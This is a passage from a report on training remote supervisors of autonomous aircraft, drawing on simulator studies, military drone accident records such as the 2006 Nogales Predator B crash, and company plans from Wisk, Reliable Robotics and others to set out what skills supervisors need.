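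Real threats are even rarer for baggage screeners, but they respond to real and fake threats in the same way, and a bag can wait while the software shows whether the threat was real. A supervisor who diverts CARGO7 in response to a fake failure has sent a healthy aircraft to the wrong airport. The company could avoid this by adding a simulated fourth aircraft to the display and sending any commands for it to a simulator. The extra aircraft would take attention from the three real ones, and the software would have to remove it immediately if a real one had a problem.

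Fake events could also provide data that laboratory experiments can't. If a company inserted one a month for each of 20 supervisors, it would have 240 results a year. If the supervisors caught 80% of the events, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, or somewhat more because several results come from each person. This would be a much better estimate of detection on the job than a two-hour experiment with students could give. It would apply only while the tests continued, since supervisors who expect a fake event every month may check more than they otherwise would.

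Frequent failures alone probably aren't enough, because people in the 1993 experiment missed most failures of the constant-reliability automation even though it failed many times an hour. Supervisors probably also need to be told which failures they missed, because otherwise they have no reason to change how they monitor.

### Emergencies that trainees can't predict

A supervisor who notices a failure may still be unable to handle it if it differs from the version they practised. Airlines often tell pilots in advance which emergencies a simulator session will contain, so a pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail practises responding to the failure but not diagnosing it. Casner, Geven and Williams argued in 2013 that this kind of training produces brittle skills, which work in the rehearsed situation but may fail in an unexpected one.

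Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO tested less predictable training with 20 airline pilots. The pilots flew a simulated light twin-engine aircraft, a type mostly unfamiliar to them, and each completed 14 practice runs with engine or rudder failures. Ten knew what would fail and practised the same failures repeatedly. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the order and varied the timing, the wind and which engine failed. Before each new pair of runs, they told these pilots only that something would go wrong.

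All the pilots then flew a circuit in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. They had practised each problem separately, but nobody had taught them how to land with both. They had to work out that slowing down too much would make the aircraft uncontrollable, and then either land fast or use very little power.

The pilots whose training was unpredictable had taken longer to identify failures during practice, but they understood and handled the surprise failure better. A company that judged the two courses by how quickly pilots responded in training would therefore have picked the worse one.

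The pilots also faced a false airspeed reading, which was unrelated to what they had practised, and the groups did not differ significantly in how they handled it. Varied practice seems to have helped pilots apply the principles they had learned to a new combination of problems, without making them better at handling surprises in general. With ten pilots per group, the experiment could have missed a modest general benefit. The researchers tested everyone straight after practice, so the results don't show how long the advantage lasts.

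Remote supervisors could use this method even without a manual mode. A trainee might lose the link during a storm deviation, then lose only the position display, then lose both while another aircraft needs a new route, instead of rehearsing "lost link in cruise". The trainee would have to diagnose each problem and choose between holding, rerouting and landing.

Some sessions should also contain no emergency, or trainees will still know that one is coming. The extra sessions can make training much more expensive. If a supervisor needs ten simulated failures a year and only one in four hour-long sessions includes a failure, the company must provide 40 hours of simulation instead of ten.

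### Short sessions or one long one

Splitting annual training into shorter sessions slows forgetting less than one might expect. Suppose a supervisor practises nine emergency procedures once each in a four-hour session every year. If the company divides those four hours into monthly 20-minute sessions, the supervisor still practises each procedure only once a year. The shorter sessions would help, though, with skills that every emergency uses, such as finding information on the display and deciding which reading to believe.

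The benefit of spacing practice is clearer if the annual session repeats each procedure. A company that has supervisors practise the lost-link procedure three times in one day could space those repetitions four months apart. Under Tatel's retention model, about 76% of supervisors would then still be competent just before their next practice, compared with 54% under the annual session. But this assumes that one repetition fully restores the skill. In the tracking experiment that Gawron reviewed, people needed two or three attempts to regain what they had lost.

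Shorter sessions also take more work to organise. *Advancements in Remote Ground Control Station Operator Pilot in Command Training Program*, by Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues, reports that NASA's simulator for drone operators needed a specialist engineer on site to set up and run each scenario. The paper recommends a simpler interface that instructors could run themselves, which might do as much to enable frequent practice as any change to the timetable.

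### NASA's course for BVLOS operators

Revesz and colleagues describe a course at NASA's Langley Research Center, which flies small eight-propeller drones. Previously, a safety pilot in the field watched each drone and could take control. The course qualified ground operators to act as pilot in command, the person responsible for the flight, with nobody in the field to take over. All five people who took it already had two lower qualifications for operating drones from a ground station.

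The trainees had three simulator sessions of about four hours, followed by live flights. One of the simulator sessions covered nine emergencies in random order, including the following:

- The drone loses GPS and starts to land automatically, but the wind may carry it across the edge of its permitted area. The trainee has to decide whether to let it land or cut the motors so that it falls.
- A light aircraft enters the area without broadcasting its position. The drone's avoidance software can't detect it, and it appears only on a separate radar-fed display. The trainee has to spot it there and command the drone down to 200 feet.
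- The avoidance software steers the drone away from traffic, and the trainee has to judge whether the manoeuvre is enough.
- Both command links fail, and another aircraft approaches while the drone is flying itself home. The trainee can only track the drone on the surveillance display and tell the rest of the crew where it is.

These exercises are close to what a supervisor without a manual mode would need. The light aircraft was an automation miss like those in the Berlin training, and trainees practised judging the software's decisions through the avoidance manoeuvre. The random order also made the course less predictable than a known list. But the trainees knew the session was about emergencies, so it did not test whether they would notice the light aircraft after a month of normal flights.

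All five trainees qualified and then completed three or four live flights each as pilot in command. Nobody had to repeat any emergency more than once. This is encouraging, but the instructors used their own judgement to decide who was competent, and there was no control group. Revesz and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend objective measures, tests before and after training, and tests of retention.

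The instructors noticed that trainees could absorb less new information after about four hours. When sessions were two or three weeks apart, trainees had often forgotten some of the earlier material and needed to review it. Qualified operators might forget more slowly than people who are still learning, but this gap is short compared with the 90 days in NASA's recency requirement for these operators.

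Instructors also had trainees explain each step of a procedure and the reason for it. The most confident trainees, many of whom had flown these drones recently and frequently, rushed and sometimes skipped steps, and their explanations revealed a shallow or mistaken understanding of some systems. Less experienced trainees responded slowly and said little to the crew at first, but their confidence and understanding improved markedly. Excusing a company's busiest supervisors from refresher training could therefore leave out some of the people who need it most.

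## Accident records of remotely piloted aircraft

Accident investigators study emergencies that were unplanned, unlike those NASA's trainees faced, and can sometimes reconstruct them second by second from recorded data. Most of the remotely piloted aircraft they have studied belonged to the US military. These aircraft broke down far more often than a modern self-flying aircraft should, and each usually had a whole crew, so few of the people involved were remote supervisors in the full sense. But they still had to understand a distant aircraft through screens, which were sometimes misleading.

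### What caused the losses

Many analysts classify the human causes of accidents with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). It has four levels: the operator's errors or rule-breaking, the conditions that made them likely, poor supervision, and decisions by the organisation. Analysts assign the causes in an accident report to categories within these levels, so one accident can appear in several categories.

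*A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) describes an Army study by Manning and colleagues that used this system. They found human error in 18 of 56 accidents (32%) between 1995 and early 2003. Decision errors contributed to six of the 18, skill-based errors to four, errors of perception to three and violations to two. None of these categories shows whether the crew had been checking too rarely.

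Williams thought the system also failed to identify design flaws in particular aircraft. He therefore sorted the accidents by aircraft type and by more specific problems, such as alarms, displays and landing errors.

| Aircraft | How it lands | Accidents | Human factors | Mechanical or electrical failure | Landing error or landing-system failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunter | By hand, from beside the runway | 32 | 47% | 50% | 22% |
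| Pioneer | By hand, from outside the ground station | 239 | 28% | 65% | 19% |
| Predator | By hand, using a nose camera | 12 | 67% | 42% | 8% |
| Shadow | Automatically | 24 | 21% | 42% | 25% |
| Global Hawk | Automatically | 3 | 1 accident | 1 accident | None identified |

Some accidents had several causes, so the percentages overlap. For most types, hardware failed at least as often as people did.

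The Pioneer averaged roughly one mishap, large or small, every 84 hours over a little more than 20,000 flight hours, so its crews were often reminded that the aircraft could fail. That rate is about 12,000 times the illustrative rate of one failure per million hours.

### The crash near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B crashed in the desert near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The aircraft was patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection, and its pilot worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives the sequence of events, and its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains what was wrong with the controls and the organisation.

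The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the Border Patrol agent who operated the camera. Each had a lever whose middle position locked the camera's iris when the console controlled the camera, but cut off fuel to the engine when the console controlled the aircraft. The lever on the camera console was usually in the middle.

The evening before, the first console had repeatedly failed to connect to the aircraft. A technician swapped processor cards between the consoles, which seemed to fix the problem, and the aircraft took off almost two hours late.

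Soon after the accident pilot came back on duty at 3 a.m., one of his screens went blank and then came back frozen. He decided to switch to the second console. The checklist required him to match its levers to those on the first console and to have a second qualified person helping. He was in a hurry, didn't use the checklist and left the lever in the middle. The recorded data show what happened next:

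- 03:32:57: Control passed to the second console, and fuel to the engine stopped.
- 03:33:01: An engine-out warning appeared on a lower screen.
- 03:33:15: The camera picture disappeared.
- 03:34:11: The aircraft entered a left turn.
- 03:35:03: The ground station lost all data from the aircraft.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The upper screen showed no engine data, because camera operators don't normally use it. The lower screen mixed the engine warning with others in no order of priority. An alarm sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant they had lost the satellite link. According to the technician, the pilot said the second console had frozen too.

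So they deliberately cut the data link. The aircraft was supposed to climb and fly a preset course until someone could reconnect, but without fuel it could only glide. To save its battery, it shut down the satellite link, which its automatic ignition needed, and the transponder that showed controllers its position. It soon sank too low for the radio link to reach. The pilot had phoned his instructor, who arrived just after the technician cut the link, looked at the controls and said they were in the wrong position.

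The NTSB found that the second console had been working, and that a quick diagnosis should have allowed the pilot to restart the engine. Cutting the link gave up the best chance of turning the fuel back on, though it would have been reasonable if both consoles had frozen.

Skill decay probably explains little of this, because the pilot seems never to have learned the procedure. He had 519 hours on the Predator A, whose console has no such lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. His records listed no specific training in switching consoles, and he had not completed the training events on handovers. Customs and Border Protection had agreed to let him fly only if an instructor was in the ground station, but the instructor was in a building across the ramp.

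Complacency in the strict sense doesn't fit well either, since the pilot noticed both the frozen screen and the loss of height. The organisations were complacent in a looser sense. A log recorded 16 lock-ups since mid-December. The aircraft had flown 1,217 hours in total, so lock-ups occurred at least once every 76 hours on average. Customs and Border Protection and General Atomics had come to treat them as routine and cleared them by restarting the system. Theories of complacency mostly concern failures too rare to keep people alert, but these were frequent, and people stopped worrying about them because they had done no serious harm.

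The NTSB named the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable cause. It listed the unresolved lock-ups, poor maintenance and weak oversight as contributing factors. One proposed design change would block a transfer of control while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions, even if the pilot had forgotten the checklist or never learned it.

The investigators also found that another pilot had set the altitude the aircraft would fly to after losing its link, and had not raised it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. A supervisor rerouting CARGO7 could easily make the same mistake.

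### Transfers of control

The lever had already caused a problem in July 2004, when the engine of a very similar Coast Guard aircraft stopped after a switch between consoles. That aircraft was high enough for the crew to restart the engine. In another accident, a Predator crew transferring control between ground stations did the checklist steps in the wrong order, turned off the engine and the stability system, and lost the aircraft.

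A Shadow crew lost two aircraft in one mission. After the first crashed, they commanded its engine to stop, but its damaged antenna never received the command. The ground station's software kept waiting for an acknowledgement. When the crew took control of a second Shadow on its approach, the software sent the engine-stop command to that aircraft.

*Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) treats transfers of control as one of three main kinds of flight-control problem. Transfers matter for remote supervision because NASA's tabletop participants expected supervisors to hand aircraft to each other routinely. Removing the control stick doesn't solve the problem, since the stop command that destroyed the second Shadow came from software. A supervisor receiving CARGO4 would need to know which commands the new station will send as soon as it takes control.

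### Handling, interface, procedure, teamwork and monitoring

Handling errors are the least relevant to an aircraft with no manual mode. In February 2016, a Reaper (the military name for the Predator B) crashed in Afghanistan while its pilot was practising a landing without engine power. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Caused Reaper Crash* reports that the pilot set the power too low and lost track of the aircraft's altitude and approach path.

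Interface problems can affect any supervisor. Williams describes a Predator keyboard on which the sequence for controlling the lights was almost the same as the one for cutting the engine. Pilots also had to go through four menus to switch off the autopilot, which took about seven seconds. Procedural errors contributed to six of the eight Predator accidents that involved human factors.

These two kinds of error often occur together. Before a training flight in Nevada, technicians misconfigured a Reaper's throttle settings, and the pilot who inspected the ground station skipped the part of the checklist that would have revealed the mistake. A different pilot then flew the aircraft and lost it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Doomed Reaper*.

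Crew coordination can get worse when someone tries to help. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes a Reaper that crashed into the sea in September 2023 after an overbearing superior made an inexperienced pilot's errors worse. A company that sends a senior colleague to help a struggling remote supervisor could have the same problem unless it decides in advance who gives the commands.

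Monitoring errors are the closest to complacency. In June 2016, a Reaper pilot in Nevada was concentrating on checklist procedures and at first missed the stall warnings, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Blames Reaper Crash in Nevada on Pilot Error*. In a take-off crash reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the pilot missed an abnormal reading on the gauge that shows the wing's angle to the airflow. Neither case clearly shows that the pilot trusted automation too much, because the first pilot was busy and people also miss gauges when flying by hand.

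### Landing by hand and landing automatically

The Hunter's pilot lands it from beside the runway with a controller like those hobbyists use for model aircraft. When the aircraft flies towards the pilot, the left and right controls are reversed from the pilot's viewpoint. The Pioneer has the same problem. Among accidents that involved human factors, landing errors contributed to seven of 15 on the Hunter and 46 of 68 on the Pioneer.

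The Shadow lands automatically, and none of its accidents involved a pilot's landing error. But its landing system failed in 6 of its 24 accidents (25%). Pilots' landing errors were involved in a slightly smaller share of accidents on the Hunter (7 of 32, or 22%) and the Pioneer (46 of 239, or 19%).

Automatic landing could still be much safer. If the Shadow's other parts were more reliable than the Hunter's, landing failures would make up a larger share of its accidents even if they were rarer per landing. Williams doesn't report the number of landings, so this can't be checked from his data. The aircraft and crews also differed. A better test would compare the rate of mishaps per landing for one type of aircraft before and after it received an automatic landing system.

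Automation can also make mistakes that a person watching the aircraft probably wouldn't. In 2000, the Navy's Fire Scout helicopter was hovering at 500 feet when damaged antennas made its software calculate its height as two feet. When it received a command to land, it descended two feet, registered a landing and shut down its engine.

Reapers can take off and land automatically, but a pilot may have to take over partway through. On 11 February 2024, a Reaper crashed beyond the end of a runway in Africa during take-off. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* puts the loss at $25.8 million. Thrust was at idle when control passed from the automatic system to the pilot, who diagnosed the problem too late. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident General Atomics MQ-9A Reaper 13-4231, Sunday 11 February 2024* lists poor crew coordination and the low altitude of the changeover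 as contributing factors. As at Nogales, the person took control of an aircraft that could not stay in the air on its current settings. An aircraft with no manual mode avoids this kind of changeover, but not changeovers between ground stations.

### Over-trust or badly designed controls?

The Global Hawk provides the best opportunity to look for complacency, because it was the most automated of the five types and its crew mainly monitored it.

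One Global Hawk landed at an alternate airport after a problem with temperature control. When the crew commanded it to taxi, it accelerated towards 155 knots and ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed. A software bug had put that speed into the mission plan, and nobody had noticed, although planners normally took three to five weeks to write and validate a plan.

Williams cites an analysis by Anthony Tvaryanas, an Air Force researcher, which suggested that Global Hawk operators didn't closely monitor the planning software and so became less able to deal with faults. Complacency could explain this, but so could the aircraft's status reports, which were in hexadecimal, a number system that programmers use, and showed no trends. Even an operator with little confidence in the software could have found the reports too hard to check.

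In one Hunter accident, a ground crew member had switched off the autopilot, which was normally on when the pilot flew from the ground station. The pilot didn't notice, perhaps assuming it was on as usual. No display showed the crew whether the autopilot was on, so checking the screens more often wouldn't have helped.

These records therefore provide much better evidence about interfaces than about over-trust. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* notes that in 1996 an Air Force advisory board had already called the interface the greatest deficiency in unmanned aircraft designs. Johnson and Shea see an irony in the Nogales crash like those Bainbridge described: greater reliance on autonomous operation makes other parts of the interaction between people and the system more important.

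These aircraft were a poor test of the complacency argument because the older types failed often. The laboratory experiments also showed that busy operators can be complacent. To distinguish complacency from overload, investigators would need to know how often the crew looked at the relevant display before anything went wrong. The Nogales logs recorded the aircraft's data and the warnings, but not where the pilot was looking.

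### Hindsight and coding

Investigators of the 2024 Reaper crash used a simulator to show that the pilot could probably have saved the aircraft by adjusting the throttle within 18 seconds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa* reports that they thought it reasonable to expect the pilot to diagnose the problem and respond sooner than that, and criticised the pilot for making an emergency radio call first. The simulation shows how much time was available, but not how long a pilot needs to work out the cause, because the investigators already knew it. They could estimate this by giving other pilots the same failure without warning, as Casner and colleagues did with instrument failures in the 747 simulator.

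Different analysts also find different causes in the same accidents. Carrigan, Long and colleagues applied HFACS to the Nogales crash in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash* and found many underlying errors that the NTSB had not addressed. Even the skipped checklist is hard to classify, since it could be a violation, a poor decision under pressure or a result of inadequate training.

According to an Air Force study described by FlightGlobal, human factors caused 12 of the 15 Predator crashes from 2004 to 2006 that did more than $1 million of damage, while mechanical failure caused 12 of 15 mishaps from 1997 to 2003. Williams, however, found human factors in 8 of 12 Predator accidents (67%) from late 1999 to 2003, before the apparent shift from mechanical to human causes. If those 12 were among the Air Force's 15, as seems likely, the Air Force attributed at least five of his eight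 human-factors accidents to mechanical failure. Williams allowed an accident to have several causes, while the Air Force looked for the primary one.

The Shadow's figures also depend on what counts as aircraft failure. Williams attributes 42% of its accidents to aircraft failure in his detailed results but 67% in his conclusion, evidently because the higher figure includes failures of the landing system.

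Like airline accident records, these files leave out most of the crews who made the same mistakes but recovered. *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008) covers 95 Predator cases, including safety incidents as well as mishaps, so it should capture some of these recoveries. But its data can't show how often crews skip a checklist and nothing happens.

### Missing flight hours

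Even if every accident's cause were coded correctly, the records would show only what share of accidents had human causes. An analyst would also need to know how much the aircraft flew to tell whether people were making dangerous mistakes more often.

According to the Air Force study's figures, human factors caused 12 serious Predator crashes in three years, after at most three in the previous seven, so the yearly number rose at least ninefold. Such crashes became slightly rarer per flight hour if the fleet flew ten times as many hours a year in the later period, but nearly twice as common if it flew only five times as many.

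Two recent reports also give mishap counts without flight hours. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) reports that the Air Force's most serious unmanned mishaps, known as Class A, rose from three in 2018 to nine in 2023, then fell to seven in 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025) gives an average of 7.2 Class A mishaps a year for the Reaper alone from fiscal 2015 to 2021, the last year for which the Air Force had updated its public data. Comparisons with older records are even harder because the cost threshold for a Class A mishap has risen from $1 million to $2.5 million.

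Mechanical failures still cause some accidents. When a Reaper lost its propeller over the Mediterranean in December 2024, investigators found no errors by the crew, who according to Task & Purpose responded correctly. The U.S. Air Force blamed an August 2025 Reaper accident on a chafed wire that had starved the engine of fuel.

### What a delivery-drone accident could add

*Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a January 2026 review, warns that early research relied heavily on military operations and may not apply to civilian ones. A delivery drone is smaller than a Reaper and may land itself, and one person may watch several. The most useful civil accident records would cover cases in which someone supervising several drones missed or mishandled a failure. Few people do that job yet, so these cases are bound to be rare.

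Accidents would also be easy to misread without better recordings. Nobody recorded the conversations in the ground station at Nogales or the phone calls made after controllers lost the aircraft, and the missing recordings hampered the investigation. The NTSB asked Customs and Border Protection to record its pilots' conversations in future. If a supervisor were watching several drones, investigators would also need to know when the fault first appeared on a screen, when the supervisor first looked at it, and what the other aircraft needed at the time. Eye tracking could show when the supervisor looked, though supervisors might reasonably object to an employer tracking their eyes all day.

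## Company plans for supervisors and the competencies they imply

Few people yet supervise several self-flying aircraft for a living, so much of what we know about the job comes from companies that hope to hire people to do it. Wisk's air taxi and Reliable Robotics' automated cargo aircraft are still in testing. EHang has approval to carry passengers in China without a pilot on board, and the delivery companies Wing and Zipline already fly commercially.

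### Wisk's planned air taxi

Wisk's Gen 6 is a four-passenger electric aircraft that takes off vertically. In Boeing and Wisk's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023), a "multi-vehicle supervisor" on the ground oversees up to three aircraft. Software flies the aircraft, so the supervisor is not a remote pilot. Wisk's *Creating a New Role in Aviation* explains that the supervisor has no stick or pedals. The supervisor can send an aircraft to another landing site, redirect it when a controller asks, or order an immediate precautionary landing. The aircraft carries out the command by itself.

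Boeing's concept also lets the supervisor command a heading or an altitude, so the job falls somewhere between commanding an autopilot and choosing from a menu. Boeing expects supervisors to need these commands only occasionally, when a controller has to steer an aircraft directly, and suggests that they might need to look after fewer aircraft while using them.

The aircraft keeps itself stable, and nobody on the ground can intervene in how it does so. It also manoeuvres automatically to avoid collisions and starts emergency procedures by itself, although the supervisor can override those procedures while the command link works.

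If the link drops, the aircraft tries to reconnect and continues along the route controllers last cleared. If it can't reconnect, its transponder broadcasts code 7400 to alert controllers to the lost link. The supervisor contacts the controller by other means and checks that the code is showing. Controllers may find this easier to handle than the "canned" holding plans they disliked at NASA's tabletop exercise, because the flights last 30 minutes at most and follow fixed routes. But one network outage could cut the link to all three aircraft, leaving the supervisor to explain three lost links at once.

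According to Aviation Week's *Wisk Aero Exec Describes Autonomy First Approach*, Wisk plans to start with three aircraft per supervisor and later move to five, eight, or even ten or more. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026) reports that Wisk considers the one-to-three ratio essential to making air taxis affordable. Wisk has tested the ratio with NASA in simulation but has not said when it might test it in flight. Boeing is more cautious and says the ratio could be one to one or one to two, depending on human factors studies and regulators' approval.

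In Boeing's concept, supervisors replace onboard pilots between 2028 and 2032. Wisk flew its second full-size Gen 6 aircraft for the first time in May 2026. AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) describes a city filing that schedules tests at a new landing pad in Hollister, California, until early 2028. Wisk expects flights in a Texas programme to help define the supervisor's role.

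Browning (2026) reports in *Archer completes acquisition of Boeing's Wisk, Insitu and SkyGrid* that Archer Aviation has completed its purchase of Wisk. Archer has been designing its own air taxi to be flown by a pilot on board, so it is unclear how closely it will follow Wisk's plan.

### Reliable Robotics' planned cargo service

Reliable Robotics adds automation to existing aircraft, starting with the Cessna Caravan, and calls the person on the ground a remote pilot. In its February 2021 tests, the remote pilot instructed a Caravan to taxi, take off, manoeuvre and land, and talked to nearby traffic through the aircraft's radios, according to I-Connect007's *Reliable Robotics Remotely Pilots Aircraft from Private Control Center* (2021). Instructing the aircraft in this way resembles commanding an autopilot more than flying by hand.

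Reliable Robotics first flew a Caravan with nobody on board in November 2023. Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics Marks First Caravan Flight Without Pilot* reports that one remote pilot supervised the 12-minute flight from 50 miles away, with visual observers on the ground. Supervising one aircraft with observers' help is very different from the imagined shift with CARGO4, CARGO7 and CARGO12.

The remote pilot still has to know what is flying nearby. In later tests, NASA sent the remote pilot traffic data from a ground radar because nobody in the cockpit could look out for other aircraft. A supervisor must therefore be able to read a traffic display and judge whether it is complete, even if software flies every avoidance manoeuvre.

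The magazine Flying reports that Reliable will introduce its system with one pilot on board. That pilot could take over if the automation failed, and losing the link to the ground would be much less serious. But the first safety record from paying customers would then mostly cover flights with a pilot on board. It could make the automation look safe without showing whether someone 50 miles away could deal with its failures.

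In April, Bloomberg (2026) reported that Reliable was still working with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify the system. The company also had a US Air Force contract, after its uncrewed system was found airworthy for military use. Reliable and the city of Albuquerque are taking part in an FAA pilot programme to test the cargo aircraft, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Visits Reliable Robotics to See How* (2026).

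### Pilotless passenger flights and drone deliveries

EHang is further ahead with approvals. China's aviation regulator certified the design of its two-seat EH216-S in October 2023 and approved two companies to run commercial passenger flights in March 2025. Passengers have no flight controls, and staff monitor the aircraft from a command centre on the ground.

The companies planned sightseeing flights as one of the first uses of the aircraft. Staff who supervise short trips over a familiar area would get plenty of practice at releasing flights but little at choosing a diversion. A good safety record on these trips would be some evidence that the aircraft are safe, but much weaker evidence of how well staff could supervise longer flights between cities.

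Wing (a sister company of Google) and Zipline deliver goods with drones that fly their routes automatically. The FAA certified Wing as an air carrier in 2019 and Zipline in 2022. Aviation Week's *Waypoint* reports that industry officials see the coming US rule on flights beyond visual line of sight as only a starting point for operating at commercial scale.

In *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements*, Adams, Uriarte and colleagues (2022) analysed a much larger operation, in which one person supervises up to 100 identical delivery drones. The study was part of the drone research that ASSURE, a group of universities, does for the FAA. The researchers based the case on public information and interviews with industry experts, and focused on the flight between take-off and arrival. They assumed predictable weather and reliable communications, but also described 38 unexpected events and ten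 distractions.

The researchers had little direct evidence. The experiments they reviewed used between two and 20 vehicles, and none was a field study of missions like the ones companies envision. They also dropped a planned simulation with real people and expanded their computer modelling instead. They studied a case with 100 drones, but this evidence does not establish 100 as a safe limit.

### Duties that remain when nobody steers

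Boeing's concept gives the fullest account of how a company might divide the work. Supervisors share a control room with a fleet manager. Wisk's *Putting the Human into Autonomous Flight with Human Oversight* says the fleet manager will handle planning, scheduling and dispatch.

| Duty | What the supervisor does | What software or colleagues do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing or stopping a flight | Accepts or rejects the plan and oversees the final checks | The fleet manager writes the plan; ground staff and software carry out the checks |
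| Speaking to controllers | Keeps up voice contact and responds to unusual instructions | Agreements made in advance and automated messages reduce routine calls |
| Judging weather and diversion | Looks for hazards on the route and chooses or approves a change | The fleet manager coordinates changes that affect many flights; the aircraft tracks its battery and possible landing sites |
| Choosing among contingency plans | Decides whether to override the aircraft's response | The aircraft starts the response by itself |
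| Noticing faults shared by a fleet | Watches the health of up to three aircraft | The fleet manager follows overall operations; the control centre monitors for cyberattacks |
| Handing over to a colleague | Passes on aircraft at shift changes and when one needs full attention | Colleagues take the other aircraft |

The supervisor's first duty is to review and accept each flight plan, and accepting it makes them responsible for the safety of the flight. The plan covers the weather, battery charge, airspace restrictions, expected delays and the aircraft's performance that day. Suppose each flight lasts 30 minutes and each aircraft then spends 15 minutes on the ground. Three aircraft would make four flights an hour, giving the supervisor a new plan to review every 15 minutes. With ten aircraft, a plan would arrive every four and a half minutes, and the supervisor would be tempted to approve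 it without reading it.

Nobody could review each flight for 100 delivery drones. If each drone started a delivery every half-hour, one would take off every 18 seconds on average. Software would have to release the flights, and the supervisor would decide when to stop them, for example by grounding every drone when the wind is rising. This decision may be harder than releasing a single flight because it comes up less often and delays every customer, which gives an unsure supervisor a reason to delay grounding them.

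Faults shared by a fleet pose a different problem, because each supervisor may see only one instance. Suppose a company has 60 aircraft in the air and 20 supervisors with three each, and a software update causes the same small navigation error in five of the aircraft. If those five are scattered at random, there is about a 69% chance that no supervisor has more than one of them. In that case, five supervisors would each see what looks like an isolated glitch. At Nogales, people saw the same console lock up repeatedly and still came to treat it as routine, so we shouldn't expect anyone to raise the alarm over a single small error. The company needs supervisors to report minor oddities and a person or software to compare the reports.

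Handing over aircraft also requires someone free to take them. Boeing would let a supervisor with an emergency pass on the other two aircraft and focus on the one in trouble, which most pilots at NASA's tabletop exercise also preferred. But if the other 19 supervisors already have three aircraft each, none can take another without exceeding the limit. The company would have to keep some supervisors below the limit or have a spare person on duty. NASA's white paper on multi-aircraft operations describes a similar arrangement, in which an aircraft can switch from shared supervision to a dedicated remote pilot. That would require a qualified person to be available at short notice.

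### What a supervisor needs to be good at

There is no agreed list of competencies for this job. Adams and colleagues found no validated classification of the tasks and no common operating procedures. They reviewed existing measurements and highlighted workload, situation awareness and attention, but could not tell which of these matter most, alone or in combination. They describe a supervisor's work as setting goals and limits, planning, monitoring, detecting poor performance or failures, and making adjustments.

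According to Unmanned Airspace's *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?*, a proposed standard from the standards body ASTM would describe how autonomy changes the human's role, instead of relying on rigid "levels" of autonomy. This seems more useful for deciding what to teach, because two aircraft with the same level of autonomy could require different supervisor training if one leaves diversions to the supervisor and the other chooses them itself. The NASA-sponsored working group on multi-aircraft operations is also studying how to divide tasks and hand over aircraft within remote crews.

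Together, the duties described in Boeing's concept, the ASSURE analysis and NASA's tabletop exercise suggest that supervisors need the following competencies. How often a supervisor uses each one would depend on the company and the route.

| Used on most shifts | Used rarely | No remaining use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking a flight plan for errors before accepting it | Deciding whether to override an automatic emergency response | Holding height, speed and heading with the controls |
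| Keeping track of several aircraft | Working out which of two conflicting readings is right | Landing by hand |
| Comparing the weather with planned routes | Choosing a landing site when the planned one is unavailable | Correcting for a crosswind by hand |
| Making routine calls to controllers | Explaining a lost link to a controller and predicting what the aircraft will do | Keeping the aircraft straight after a motor fails |
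| Briefing a colleague at a shift change | Recognising that several small faults have the same cause | Recovering from a stall with the controls |
| Reporting minor faults | Handing over healthy aircraft during an emergency | |

The difference between the first two columns can be very large. A supervisor who spends 1,000 hours a year watching three of these air taxis would accept about 4,000 flight plans. If one flight in 1,000 needs a diversion, the supervisor would handle four diversions a year. If one in 100,000 needs the supervisor to order a precautionary landing, they would do so about once every 25 years. These rates are only illustrative, but the same person could easily be very good at accepting flight plans, passable at handling diversions and almost unpractised at ordering precautionary landings.

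As with reroutes, approving 4,000 sound flight plans gives a supervisor no practice at finding a bad one. The company could occasionally insert a faulty plan before take-off, when a mistake would only cause a short delay. This would be much safer than faking a failure in flight.

Competencies can also move between columns as companies improve their systems. Wisk hopes to reduce or eliminate calls to controllers for individual take-offs, and Boeing expects most of the remaining calls to be about avoiding other traffic. Fewer calls would free up time to supervise more aircraft. But supervisors would lose the routine calls that keep them fluent, and would speak to controllers mainly when something unusual was happening. Similarly, if the fleet manager's software starts choosing nearly all the weather diversions, the supervisor will get less practice at judging the few it gets wrong.

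The last column lists physical skills, but the knowledge behind them is still useful. Suppose a controller tells an air taxi to turn away from its destination for five minutes. The supervisor doesn't need to know how to fly the turn, but should realise that the detour uses battery and may put the planned landing site out of reach. Software will calculate the reserve, but a supervisor with no sense of what the aircraft can do would struggle to notice an implausible answer.

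Wisk has tested its controls with pilots and non-pilots but has not released the detailed results, which could help show whether supervisors need flying experience to acquire this knowledge. Wisk also leaves open whether supervisors should be qualified as pilots, air traffic controllers or both.

### Whether removing the stick removes the problem

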